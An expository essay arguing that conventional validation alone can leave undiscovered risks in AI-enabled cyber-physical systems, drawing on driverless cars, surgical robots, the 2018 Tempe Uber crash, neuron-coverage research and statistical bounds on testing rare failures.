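# Why Conventional Validation Alone Can Leave Undiscovered Risks in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems

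## What AI-enabled cyber-physical systems are and how they are usually validated

An AI-enabled cyber-physical system is a machine whose software senses and acts on the physical world, with at least one function learned from data. Driverless cars and some surgical robots are examples. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) uses both as examples of cyber-physical systems in general, which it describes as engineered combinations of algorithms and physical parts. A learned component is a part produced by training rather than by someone writing its rules, such as an object detector or a motion policy (a function that picks the machine's next movement).

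Makers test these machines mostly with methods that engineers developed for brakes, flight controls and hand-written code. Conventional validation here means testing against requirements, measuring code coverage, injecting faults, measuring accuracy on held-out data, running fixed lists of scenarios and conducting limited trials, all before release and on one version of the product. Many safety engineers argue that a machine can pass all these tests and still have dangerous failure modes that no one has discovered.

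### From sensor to movement

Suppose a person steps off the kerb at night, forty metres ahead of a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo. The car first collects measurements from three kinds of sensor, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Cameras record signs, colours and lights. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures three-dimensional shape, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A stored high-definition map adds the layout of the street.

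Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the learned components that do the next part. A Sensor Fusion Encoder merges the sensor streams over time and outputs objects, their meaning, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry further detail to the next network. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini and then on Waymo's own driving data, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road with otherwise clear lanes, where it is sensible to turn around. Both networks feed a World Decoder, which predicts what the pedestrian and other road users will do and generates a trajectory for the car. A separate onboard layer checks that trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer AI-based too, so it also appears to be at least partly learned.

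The last step is control, which turns the trajectory into steering and braking. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cyber-physical systems withstand disturbances, divides an autonomous vehicle into perception, planning and control. Planning runs on several timescales at once, from the whole trip down to fractions of a second, while control acts within a few milliseconds. Engineers have long written control equations by hand, so control does not require machine learning.

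With most surgical robots in hospitals, a surgeon sits at a console, and the computer translates the movements of hand, wrist and fingers into smaller movements of the instruments inside the patient. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classifies most commercial systems as Level 0, meaning they have no autonomy. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), developers mainly apply machine learning to one portion of an operation: recognising organs, tracking instruments, identifying the phase of the surgery, or performing a single skill such as suturing.

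*SRT-H* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a research robot in which two learned policies control a pair of arms that surgeons ordinarily operate by hand. The robot carried out the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal on animal organs. The high-level policy uses camera images to produce an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction of a mistake. The low-level policy converts that instruction and the images into a path for the arms, and conventional motor control then moves the joints. Both policies learned by imitating recordings of people doing the same steps.

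In both machines, the output of one cycle changes the input of the next. When the car brakes, the pedestrian appears to grow more slowly in the next camera frame, and when the robot pulls on a duct, the tissue shifts. A closed-loop test preserves this feedback, either in a simulator or in the real world. An open-loop test feeds the software recorded inputs, which stay the same regardless of the software's output. Waymo compares open-loop testing to walking around inside a video recording, where the other traffic does not react to the car.

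### Faults, insufficiencies and the conditions of use

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, while validation checks whether it is fit for its use. A car maker might require that a car brake for every object its detector labels as a pedestrian within fifty metres, and testers can verify that it does. But if the detector labels a person pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, the requirement does not apply, so the car can meet it and still be unfit for the street.

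In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies' account of the federal investigation, the perception software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the braking came late. Nothing in that account had broken. Engineers use "fault" only for a defect, such as a dead sensor, a corrupted memory cell or code that departs from its design. When every part works as designed but the behaviour is still unsafe, they call the problem a functional insufficiency, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448.

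A failure mode is one way in which a system can behave wrongly, and a hazard is a state or behaviour that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Losing track of a cyclist for a second is a failure mode of a detector. The resulting hazard, a car that holds its speed towards the cyclist, arises only if nothing downstream compensates for the loss. On an empty road, the same lapse harms nobody. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system in its surroundings and is different from a component's error rate. Bagchi and colleagues make the same point about resilience, which they see as arising from the interactions among hardware, software and human users.

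The surroundings also need a boundary. This is the operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. A driverless taxi is a "Level 4" vehicle on the industry's scale of automation because it drives itself without human help, but only inside a domain that its maker has defined. Surgical devices have a rough counterpart in their approved use, which names the procedures and the patients. A clear boundary helps testers, who can leave out snow if the car never drives in it. But the domain is still large, and the review *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats testing it exhaustively as infeasible. It describes the realistic goal as a defensible, probabilistic argument that the maker has tested enough.

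### The conventional sequence of tests

Two international standards guide this work in the car industry. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems of all kinds, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Under both, engineers list the hazards that malfunctions could cause, rate them, and use the ratings to set how strict the design and testing must be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as a plausible case for level 1 and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft for level 4, which requires more redundancy and more rigorous tests. ISO 26262 has its own scale, based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it, a factor poorly suited to vehicles without a driver.

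Development traditionally follows the V-model, in which each stage of design on the way down (requirements, architecture, individual units) has a matching stage of testing on the way up. Engineers build a test and a safety argument for each failure mechanism they have identified, and a regulator, or the company through its own documentation process, judges both. This approach is sound when engineers have identified nearly all the ways the system can fail.

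For example, to validate the function that stops a car for a pedestrian, engineers first write requirements, such as a maximum stopping distance at a given speed on a dry road. Requirement-based tests compare the car's behaviour with these requirements and catch cases where developers overlooked or misread one. The requirement is also the test oracle, the standard for deciding whether an output was correct.

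Unit tests run small pieces of the program in isolation, and code coverage measures what share of the lines or branches the tests have executed. If a programmer wrote a branch for missing radar readings and no test has run it, the coverage report shows that branch as unexecuted. This works because a special case in hand-written code usually has its own branch. A neural network, however, performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a test with one image can execute nearly all of its code without showing how it behaves on other images.

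In fault injection, engineers deliberately disconnect a camera, flip bits in memory or delay a message, then check whether the car detects the problem and slows to a safe stop. Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the real onboard computer to a simulator that supplies its sensor signals and receives its commands. These tests reveal late messages, mismatched units and overloaded processors before anyone risks a prototype. Both methods target malfunctions, and they remain nearly as useful for cars with learned components, whose hardware can still fail.

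Held-out accuracy comes from machine learning, not safety engineering. Developers set aside part of their labelled data before training and later count the network's errors on it, which exposes a network that has merely memorised its training examples. The National Academies note that a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is considered excellent, whereas established safety methods support failure rates below 10⁻⁹ in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because the first rate is per image and the second is normally per hour of operation. A car also combines many frames from several sensors, so one misread frame rarely determines what it does. Even so, statistical learning alone is very unlikely to close a gap that large, as the Academies also conclude.

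Scenario tests return to the whole vehicle. Testers list situations known to be dangerous, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and run each new version through them in simulation or on a track. These tests are good at catching regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. Track and road trials follow, and can reveal what the list and simulator left out. Waymo also tests on closed courses, and says that nobody can find every edge case on the road.

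Surgical devices go through different tests in a similar progression. On the bench, engineers measure positioning accuracy, grip force and electrical safety. Tests on excised tissue show whether the instrument cuts and holds real material, and tests on live animals add bleeding and breathing movement. Clinical studies, where regulators require them, add human anatomy, disease and the habits of an operating team. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* describes a 2026 example from San Diego, in which surgeons controlled humanoid robots remotely. The team went from laboratory simulations through animal trials to complete operations, also on animals. The robots needed recalibration during the procedure and took longer than usual. Live tests are good for finding such problems because they appear in the first few operations.

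### Why this worked before

A handful of measurements of a mechanical system can cover an infinite number of cases. The review *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains this by two properties, continuity and monotonicity. Continuity means that a small change in conditions produces a small change in the result, and monotonicity means that the result moves in one direction as a condition changes. For example, if a car stops in time at 60 kilometres an hour, it will also stop in time at 50 and 40 with everything else equal, so nobody has to test those speeds.

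Software never had this advantage, because one wrong character can change how an entire program behaves. The same review describes the range of situations that ordinary information technology faces as vast and irregular. Programmers compensated with coverage measurements, design reviews, tests in stages from component to integrated system, and randomly generated inputs. In safety-critical machines, they also initially kept the software small and physically separate from the rest, so that they could check it much as they would a mechanical part. Most importantly, they had a specification and a readable program, and could trace one to the other.

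Conventional validation has often produced very good results. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Testing was only one cause of that record, alongside redundancy, pilot training and decades of accident investigation. Still, given that record, anyone who claims that conventional validation falls short for learned components needs to explain what has changed.

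In a learned component, millions or billions of numerical parameters replace the readable program, and developers often chose learning because they could not write the specification. Testers also cannot assume that similar inputs will produce similar outputs. In a well-known demonstration, a change to a photograph of a school bus too small for a person to notice led an image classifier called AlexNet to label it an ostrich. This shows that a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on another that looks the same. It cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur on an ordinary street, because the change was a deliberate attack on an early network.

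### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

1. The specification is incomplete. Nobody has written down the correct behaviour for every situation that the system will meet.
2. Rare failures escape affordable testing. A failure can be dangerous and yet so infrequent that a feasible number of test runs will probably miss it.
3. Test data differ from use. The conditions in which the machine works depart from those that supplied its training and test examples, a difference known as distribution shift.
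4. Components interact. Parts that each pass their own tests can behave unsafely together.

Conclusion: a system can pass all of conventional validation and still have dangerous failure modes that nobody has identified.

The main premise is that failures are rare, which is what keeps them hidden. If they were common, road trials would reveal them whatever the specification had left out. The other premises rule out ways an engineer might make up for a limited number of tests. With a complete specification and a program that could be analysed, an engineer might be able to prove the untested cases correct. Data that matched the conditions of use would at least allow a statistical bound on the failure rate. If safe parts always made a safe whole, testers could deal with each part separately, where rare conditions are easier to produce. To defend conventional validation for a particular system,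 an objector needs to show that at least one of these methods works well enough there.

No finite set of tests can rule out every failure in a kettle or an airliner, so one could object that the conclusion is trivial. But systems differ in how much an engineer can infer from the tests they pass. For a kettle, an engineer can use physics to infer nearly everything between the measurements. Test results support very little inference about a learned driver on a city street, partly because, as Varshney and Alemzadeh observe, such a system has too many possible outcomes to list, let alone rate for harm. The argument is therefore informative only to the extent that its premises hold strongly, which is a question for evidence.

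The conclusion is also only that risks can remain undiscovered after a system passes its tests. It doesn't establish that any particular car or robot on the market has a dangerous failure mode that its maker has missed. Establishing that requires evidence from the field, such as crash investigations, recalls and injury reports. Even field evidence is limited, because a failure mode that somebody can point to is no longer undiscovered. The best available evidence is historical cases in which a product passed its tests, went into use, and then failed in a way its makers had not foreseen. A run of such cases makes it reasonable to expect more from similar products, but this inference is inductive and weakens as designs and methods change.

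A system that rarely causes harm can still have undiscovered failure modes. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Even if the company's figure is right, the cars could still fail in ways that nobody has found, while passengers could be much safer in them than with a human at the wheel. Engineers call the risk that remains after all safety measures residual risk, and the undiscovered part of it may be large or small. A low crash rate limits how much harm undiscovered failures can have done so far on the roads where the cars have driven, but it does not identify those failures.

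Finally, the thesis is that conventional validation can leave risks undiscovered when it is used alone. The conventional tests are still necessary, since a car that fails them should not be on the road. Other methods may find more failures or limit the damage from those that nobody finds. They include runtime monitors, which watch the system in operation and trigger a safe response, and safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Waymo already goes well beyond conventional validation. By its own account, it runs closed-loop simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts, uses a separate AI model to flag bad driving across tens of billions of simulated miles, and retrains its software on what the fleet encounters after release. Showing that a fixed list of scenarios is inadequate therefore doesn't show that Waymo's practice is. But Waymo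 also says that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that simulation and human supervision tend to hide, so even a developer with all of these methods expects to discover some problems only in service.

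## Learned components have no complete specification to test against

A test compares what a system does with what it should do, so someone must first specify the correct behavior. For brakes, engineers can specify a maximum stopping distance at a given speed. For a pedestrian detector, they would need a rule that separates every image containing a pedestrian from every image without one, and nobody has such a rule. Defining a pedestrian as "an upright figure on two legs" excludes wheelchair users and includes shop mannequins, and each correction to the definition brings new exceptions.

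Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, discuss the possibility that this kind of perception is "inherently unspecifiable", an idea they take from earlier work on driver assistance. They point to psychological evidence that rules capture everyday human categories only in part, and examples have to supply the rest. If that is right, even a more diligent team could not fill in the missing specification. Developers use examples instead of a specification by collecting images, having people mark the pedestrians in them, and training a network on the marked images.

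Surgery has the same difficulty. In a gallbladder removal, the instruction "cut the cystic duct between the clips" is clear to someone who can tell the cystic duct from the bile duct beside it. But inflammation, fat and scar tissue change how both ducts look, and anatomy varies between patients. The rule for where to cut therefore depends on a judgement nobody has fully written down. SRT-H, the research robot described earlier, learned its steps from recordings of people performing them.

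Engineers can still write requirements at a higher level. "Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement, and Salay and colleagues note that engineers can trace it to the hazard it addresses. But it doesn't give a tester the right answer for an image no person has looked at.

### The test oracle problem

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle, the standard for judging an output, as a partial function *D* that maps a sequence of test activities *a* (the inputs given and the responses observed) to "true" or "false". "Partial" means that *D* gives no verdict for some sequences. They compare *D* with an imaginary oracle, *G*, that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D(a)* implies *G(a)*), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (*G(a)* implies *D(a)*).

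Barr and colleagues use the example of a program that squares its input. With input *i* and output *o*, the oracle is the equation *o = i²*, which can be used to check every run of the program, including runs nobody has thought of yet.

A labelled data set is also an oracle, but it covers only the images it contains. If those images are a fair sample of what the car will see, a tester can use them to estimate how often the detector fails, but not to identify which unlabelled images it fails on.

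Labels can also be wrong. If an annotator overlooks a person in the shadows, a detector that misses the same person passes the test, so the oracle is unsound. More careful labelling helps, but *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that companies usually buy labels from outside firms and that these can be expensive.

Researchers have therefore looked for oracles that need no labels. One is the metamorphic relation, a statement of how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, slightly darkening a photograph of a road shouldn't change which way a car steers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a steering network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design that correctly turned left on one image, then turned right into the guardrail on a darker copy. Nobody had to label either image to see that something was wrong. But a relation like this only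 requires the two outputs to agree, so a detector that misses the same pedestrian in both images satisfies it.

Pei and colleagues found the errors by comparing the outputs of several independently trained networks on the same input. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. This method has a similar weakness, because networks trained on similar data may share a blind spot and agree on the wrong answer.

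A whole car can be tested against a simpler oracle, which is that it should not hit anything. *Open issues of validating AI components* calls this an "anti-spec" and describes how the IEEE 2846 standard supports it by setting out what a car may assume about the speed and manoeuvres of other road users. This is probably the best answer to the oracle problem, because a simulator has the position of each person and can detect a collision without any definition of "pedestrian". On its own the oracle is too crude, because it would accept a car that passed ten centimetres from a cyclist. Testers can make it much more useful by adding minimum distances and limits on braking, but it still applies only to the runs they carry out.

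### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers learn little about a neural network from code coverage, because the network performs much the same arithmetic on every image. Pei and colleagues found that a single randomly chosen input executed 100 percent of the code in most of the systems they tested.

A network's output for an image depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers could train the same program to recognise tumours or traffic lights, and a code coverage report would look much the same for both. Testers usually can't find a defect in a network's behaviour by looking for unexecuted lines of code.

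Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron is one of the small computing units in a network, and it outputs a number for each input. The tester picks a threshold *t* and counts the neurons whose output exceeds it for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with output above *t* on at least one test) ÷ (total number of neurons)

The single inputs that executed all the code covered less than 10 percent of the neurons, so the new measure could at least distinguish a tiny test set from a large one. Pei and colleagues then searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage while making similar networks disagree. They found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and their inputs reached about 34 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. Because they searched for disagreement and coverage together, the number of errors doesn't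 show how much coverage contributed. *DeepTest* (2017) found that neuron coverage varied with the steering output of driving networks, which gave the measure some support, and concluded that coverage could guide the search for unusual cases.

Neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so it can miss failures that occur only when certain neurons are active together. In Pei and colleagues' own hypothetical example, a network has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and it mistakes a clown's face for a car when both are active. Ordinary test sets contain few clowns, and photographs of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without testing the combination that fails.

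Later studies tested whether networks with higher coverage are better. For *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers and attacked each one with three methods for finding small, harmful changes to an image. They retrained each classifier on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. They then measured eight kinds of coverage and two kinds of robustness, meaning resistance to such changes. Coverage and robustness had only a limited correlation, and raising coverage did not help to raise robustness.

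*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) supported an earlier finding by Yan and colleagues that test generators guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than those guided by gradients. Gradient-guided generators calculate directly how to change an image to increase the network's error. The study also found that retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that coverage-guided testing had uncovered. Coverage-guided testing may therefore find fewer defects overall but still find some that remain after this retraining.

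Research practice has made the question harder to settle. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers from leading software engineering venues. In 21 of them, the proposed method did not improve the network's accuracy, robustness or performance on new kinds of data. Nineteen of those 21 methods generated new test inputs, which the researchers judged only by how much coverage they added. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that coverage tracks quality weakly at best, which would make it a poor way to judge those inputs.

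This evidence counts against particular measures, and Dong and colleagues used small pictures of digits and everyday objects, which differ greatly from street scenes. A better measure could exist. *NPC* (2022), for example, measures coverage over paths that represent a network's decision logic, which is closer to the branches of a program. But even if a test set exercised everything inside a network, the tester would still need an oracle to know which outputs were wrong.

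### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

The software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists 75 development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units. Salay and colleagues assessed whether an engineer could use each of those 34 on a learned component, and sorted the techniques into three groups.

| Group | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it stands | Testing at boundary values; fault injection | The technique works from outside the code, or engineers can break links and change weights inside the network |
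| Usable after adaptation | Walk-through of the design with colleagues | People cannot read a network's logic directly |
| Not applicable | Ban on using one variable name for several things | A trained network has no counterpart |

About 40 percent of the techniques fell into the "not applicable" group. Other papers often repeat this figure, including *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020). The figure can exaggerate the loss, because some of these techniques are rules of good style for languages such as C. A neural network has no variable names, for example, so lacking a rule about them does not make it more dangerous. Salay and colleagues point out that the bias toward such languages also makes it difficult to accept functional programming languages. They recommend that the standard state the purpose of each technique,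 such as making the design easier to understand, so that engineers can look for another way to achieve it.

The figure may be too favourable in another respect. Boundary-value testing counts as usable because it doesn't depend on how the component works inside. A tester can check a speed limiter by trying values just below and just above the limit. But to test a pedestrian detector this way, the tester would need to know where "pedestrian" ends and "not a pedestrian" begins, and nobody has specified that boundary.

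The count also does not cover a structural problem with ISO 26262, which assumes that engineers specify each component fully and then check each refinement of the design against the specification above it. For a learned component, the training set partly replaces the specification, and Salay and colleagues object that such a set is necessarily incomplete. Retraining, even on the same data, can also produce a network with a different internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

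Practitioners came to similar conclusions. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held a series of workshops with automotive experts in Sweden and reported that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They specifically named source code review and exhaustive coverage testing as methods that do not apply.

### The Tempe crash

The 2018 death in Tempe shows how a gap in a specification can let an unreliable classification lead to a collision. Uber's test vehicle, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour with an operator in the driver's seat. It struck a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The table summarises the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstruction of how the software classified her, published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental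 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
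| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected her in time, and the software tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. An unknown object had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Each time her class changed, the software therefore stopped using the evidence that she was moving sideways, towards the car's lane.

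Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could still predict a path across the road from a person's observed speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than its limits allowed. It held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision.

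The requirement-based test most likely to catch this would have used a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. The path predictor would have passed a test against its design, because it was designed to discard an object's history when the object was reclassified. The software could also have passed an accuracy test if few of the images showed people pushing bicycles. It might even have passed a test with a dummy walking across the middle of a block, as long as it kept labelling the dummy a pedestrian.

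Such a test was feasible. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran one on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. Uber was able to run a similar test on its own software, but someone first had to think of requiring it.

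Much of the Tempe failure was therefore an ordinary omission, which makes it a somewhat weaker example of something that cannot be specified. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road where there was no crossing, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies. An engineer could have written "expect people to cross anywhere" and "keep an object's history when its label changes" without defining a pedestrian. Uber added both rules afterwards. In the company's simulation, the revised software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation replayed a crash whose details were already known, and the software had changed in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the two rules.

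But no engineer could have written a rule that guarantees the right label for a person pushing a bicycle. Engineers could have made the rest of the software less dependent on that label.

Also, the Tempe vehicle was a prototype, not a finished product that had passed its validation, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

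### Requirements on data, performance and operating conditions

An engineer could argue that a rule for "pedestrian" is unnecessary because developers can specify everything around it. Salay and colleagues suggested that developers write detailed requirements for training and test data and check the data against them. A follow-up study, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, adapted that part for components trained on labelled examples, and proposed new requirements to fill gaps.

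Two later documents turn this approach into a procedure. ISO/PAS 8800 is a 2024 international specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. A team using AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system and derives safety requirements for the component's performance and robustness. The team then sets requirements for the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and gathers evidence that the data and the trained component meet their requirements.

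Under such requirements, the detector in a car like Uber's might have to work at night on roads with a 45-mile-an-hour limit. The test data might have to include people pushing bicycles, prams and shopping trolleys, and the detector might have to find at least a stated share of each group at 80 metres. Testers could then fail a component for a specific reason, and an assessor could ask why a group is missing from the list. A team that worked this way would have had a good chance of noticing the problem before the Tempe crash.

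Three things remain unspecified, however. The list of groups contains only those somebody thought of, and there are soon too many combinations to list. Ten attributes such as lighting, clothing and posture, with five values each, give nearly ten million combinations, most of which no data set will contain. The labels still depend on human judgement, for instance about whether a child on a toy tractor is a pedestrian or a vehicle. A performance target limits the number of errors but not how they are distributed across groups. A detector that finds 99.9 percent of pedestrians could meet its target while missing most of those in a small group that nobody listed.

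Partial rules help with some of this. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets software discard false detections such as a lamp post. Someone on stilts would break the rule, but that is rare. The larger limitation is that such a rule only removes detections. To catch a pedestrian the detector missed, engineers would need a rule for determining when a person is definitely present.

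Human drivers have no written definition of a pedestrian either, but examiners can license them after a short drive because examiners have long experience of other people. Someone who recognises pedestrians during the test will almost certainly recognise one pushing a bicycle. *Open issues of validating AI components* observes that the legal standard of a reasonable driver rests on humans' understanding of other humans. Nobody yet has comparable grounds for predicting what a network will do outside its test set.

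For high-risk functions, Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could lower the error rate enough, and they recommend backups such as a second recogniser trained on different data. Whether a component needs such a backup depends on its error rate in the situations that matter. To measure that rate, a team has to find enough of those situations to test, but some are rare, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a main road at night.

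## How little passed tests say about rare failures

Suppose a car fails to brake for a person pushing a bicycle across a dark main road once in every 10,000 such encounters. If a team stages 100 of them on a test track, the car has a 99 percent chance of stopping every time. The team's report would then look exactly like the report on a car that never fails. More tests make the two cars easier to tell apart, and a short calculation gives the number needed.

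### The bound from a clean record

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails on any one test, and suppose that the tests are independent of each other. The system passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* passes, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

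(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. A hundred clean tests therefore support a claim that the system fails at most 3 percent of the time. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean tests. With very few tests, 3/*n* slightly overstates the bound. For ten clean tests it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

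Engineers call this a bound at 95 percent confidence, meaning that a system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all *n* tests. The 95 percent is not the probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on how likely it was to be good before anyone tested it.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the calculation to driverless cars, treating each mile as a test and each death as a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* is about 275 million miles, all of which must be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous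 mode.

Current figures are similar. The US road safety agency's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (NHTSA, 2026) projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an agency estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the whole year. As human drivers get safer, a driverless car needs more miles without a death to show that it is as safe as they are, and the number of miles depends even more on the place than on the year.

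| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 |
| United States, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 |
| United States, 2025 (projected) | 1.10 | 272 |
| United States, first half of 2026 (estimated) | 1.02 | 294 |
| Rhode Island, 2025 (lowest state) | 0.47 | 637 |
| New Mexico, 2025 (highest state) | 1.59 | 188 |

A test this strict would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the 2025 human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 272 million miles without a death, and even a car ten times as safe as human drivers would fail about one time in four. A developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some deaths. Allowing one death raises the distance to about 431 million miles, and allowing two raises it to about 572 million.

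The developer must make that choice before starting. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) explains why in its analysis of ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, which contains the same formula. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. If that happens during the test drive, the engineers must not keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because unsafe systems would then pass more than 5 percent of the time. Depending on how severe the failure could be, they may have to modify the system and start a new test.

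Measuring a death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20 percent of its true value requires about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the 2013 human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars. More common harms require far fewer miles. Police and other authorities recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

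Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, on cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person. The draft suggests about as much real-world test driving for these cars as for today's driver-assistance systems. This is less than the distance given by the usual formula, which would not be feasible to drive.

### Flight software and the billion-hour requirement

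Software engineers knew about this problem long before companies tried to sell driverless cars. Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight in its critical systems. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. They consider the requirement reasonable, given this risk and the many critical systems on each aircraft.

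In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for a similarly rare failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

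Butler and Finelli also examined whether reliability growth models could replace lengthy testing of a program's final version. These models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after its next repair. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Even this estimate generously assumes that the trend continues, since nobody has observed it anywhere near such low failure rates.

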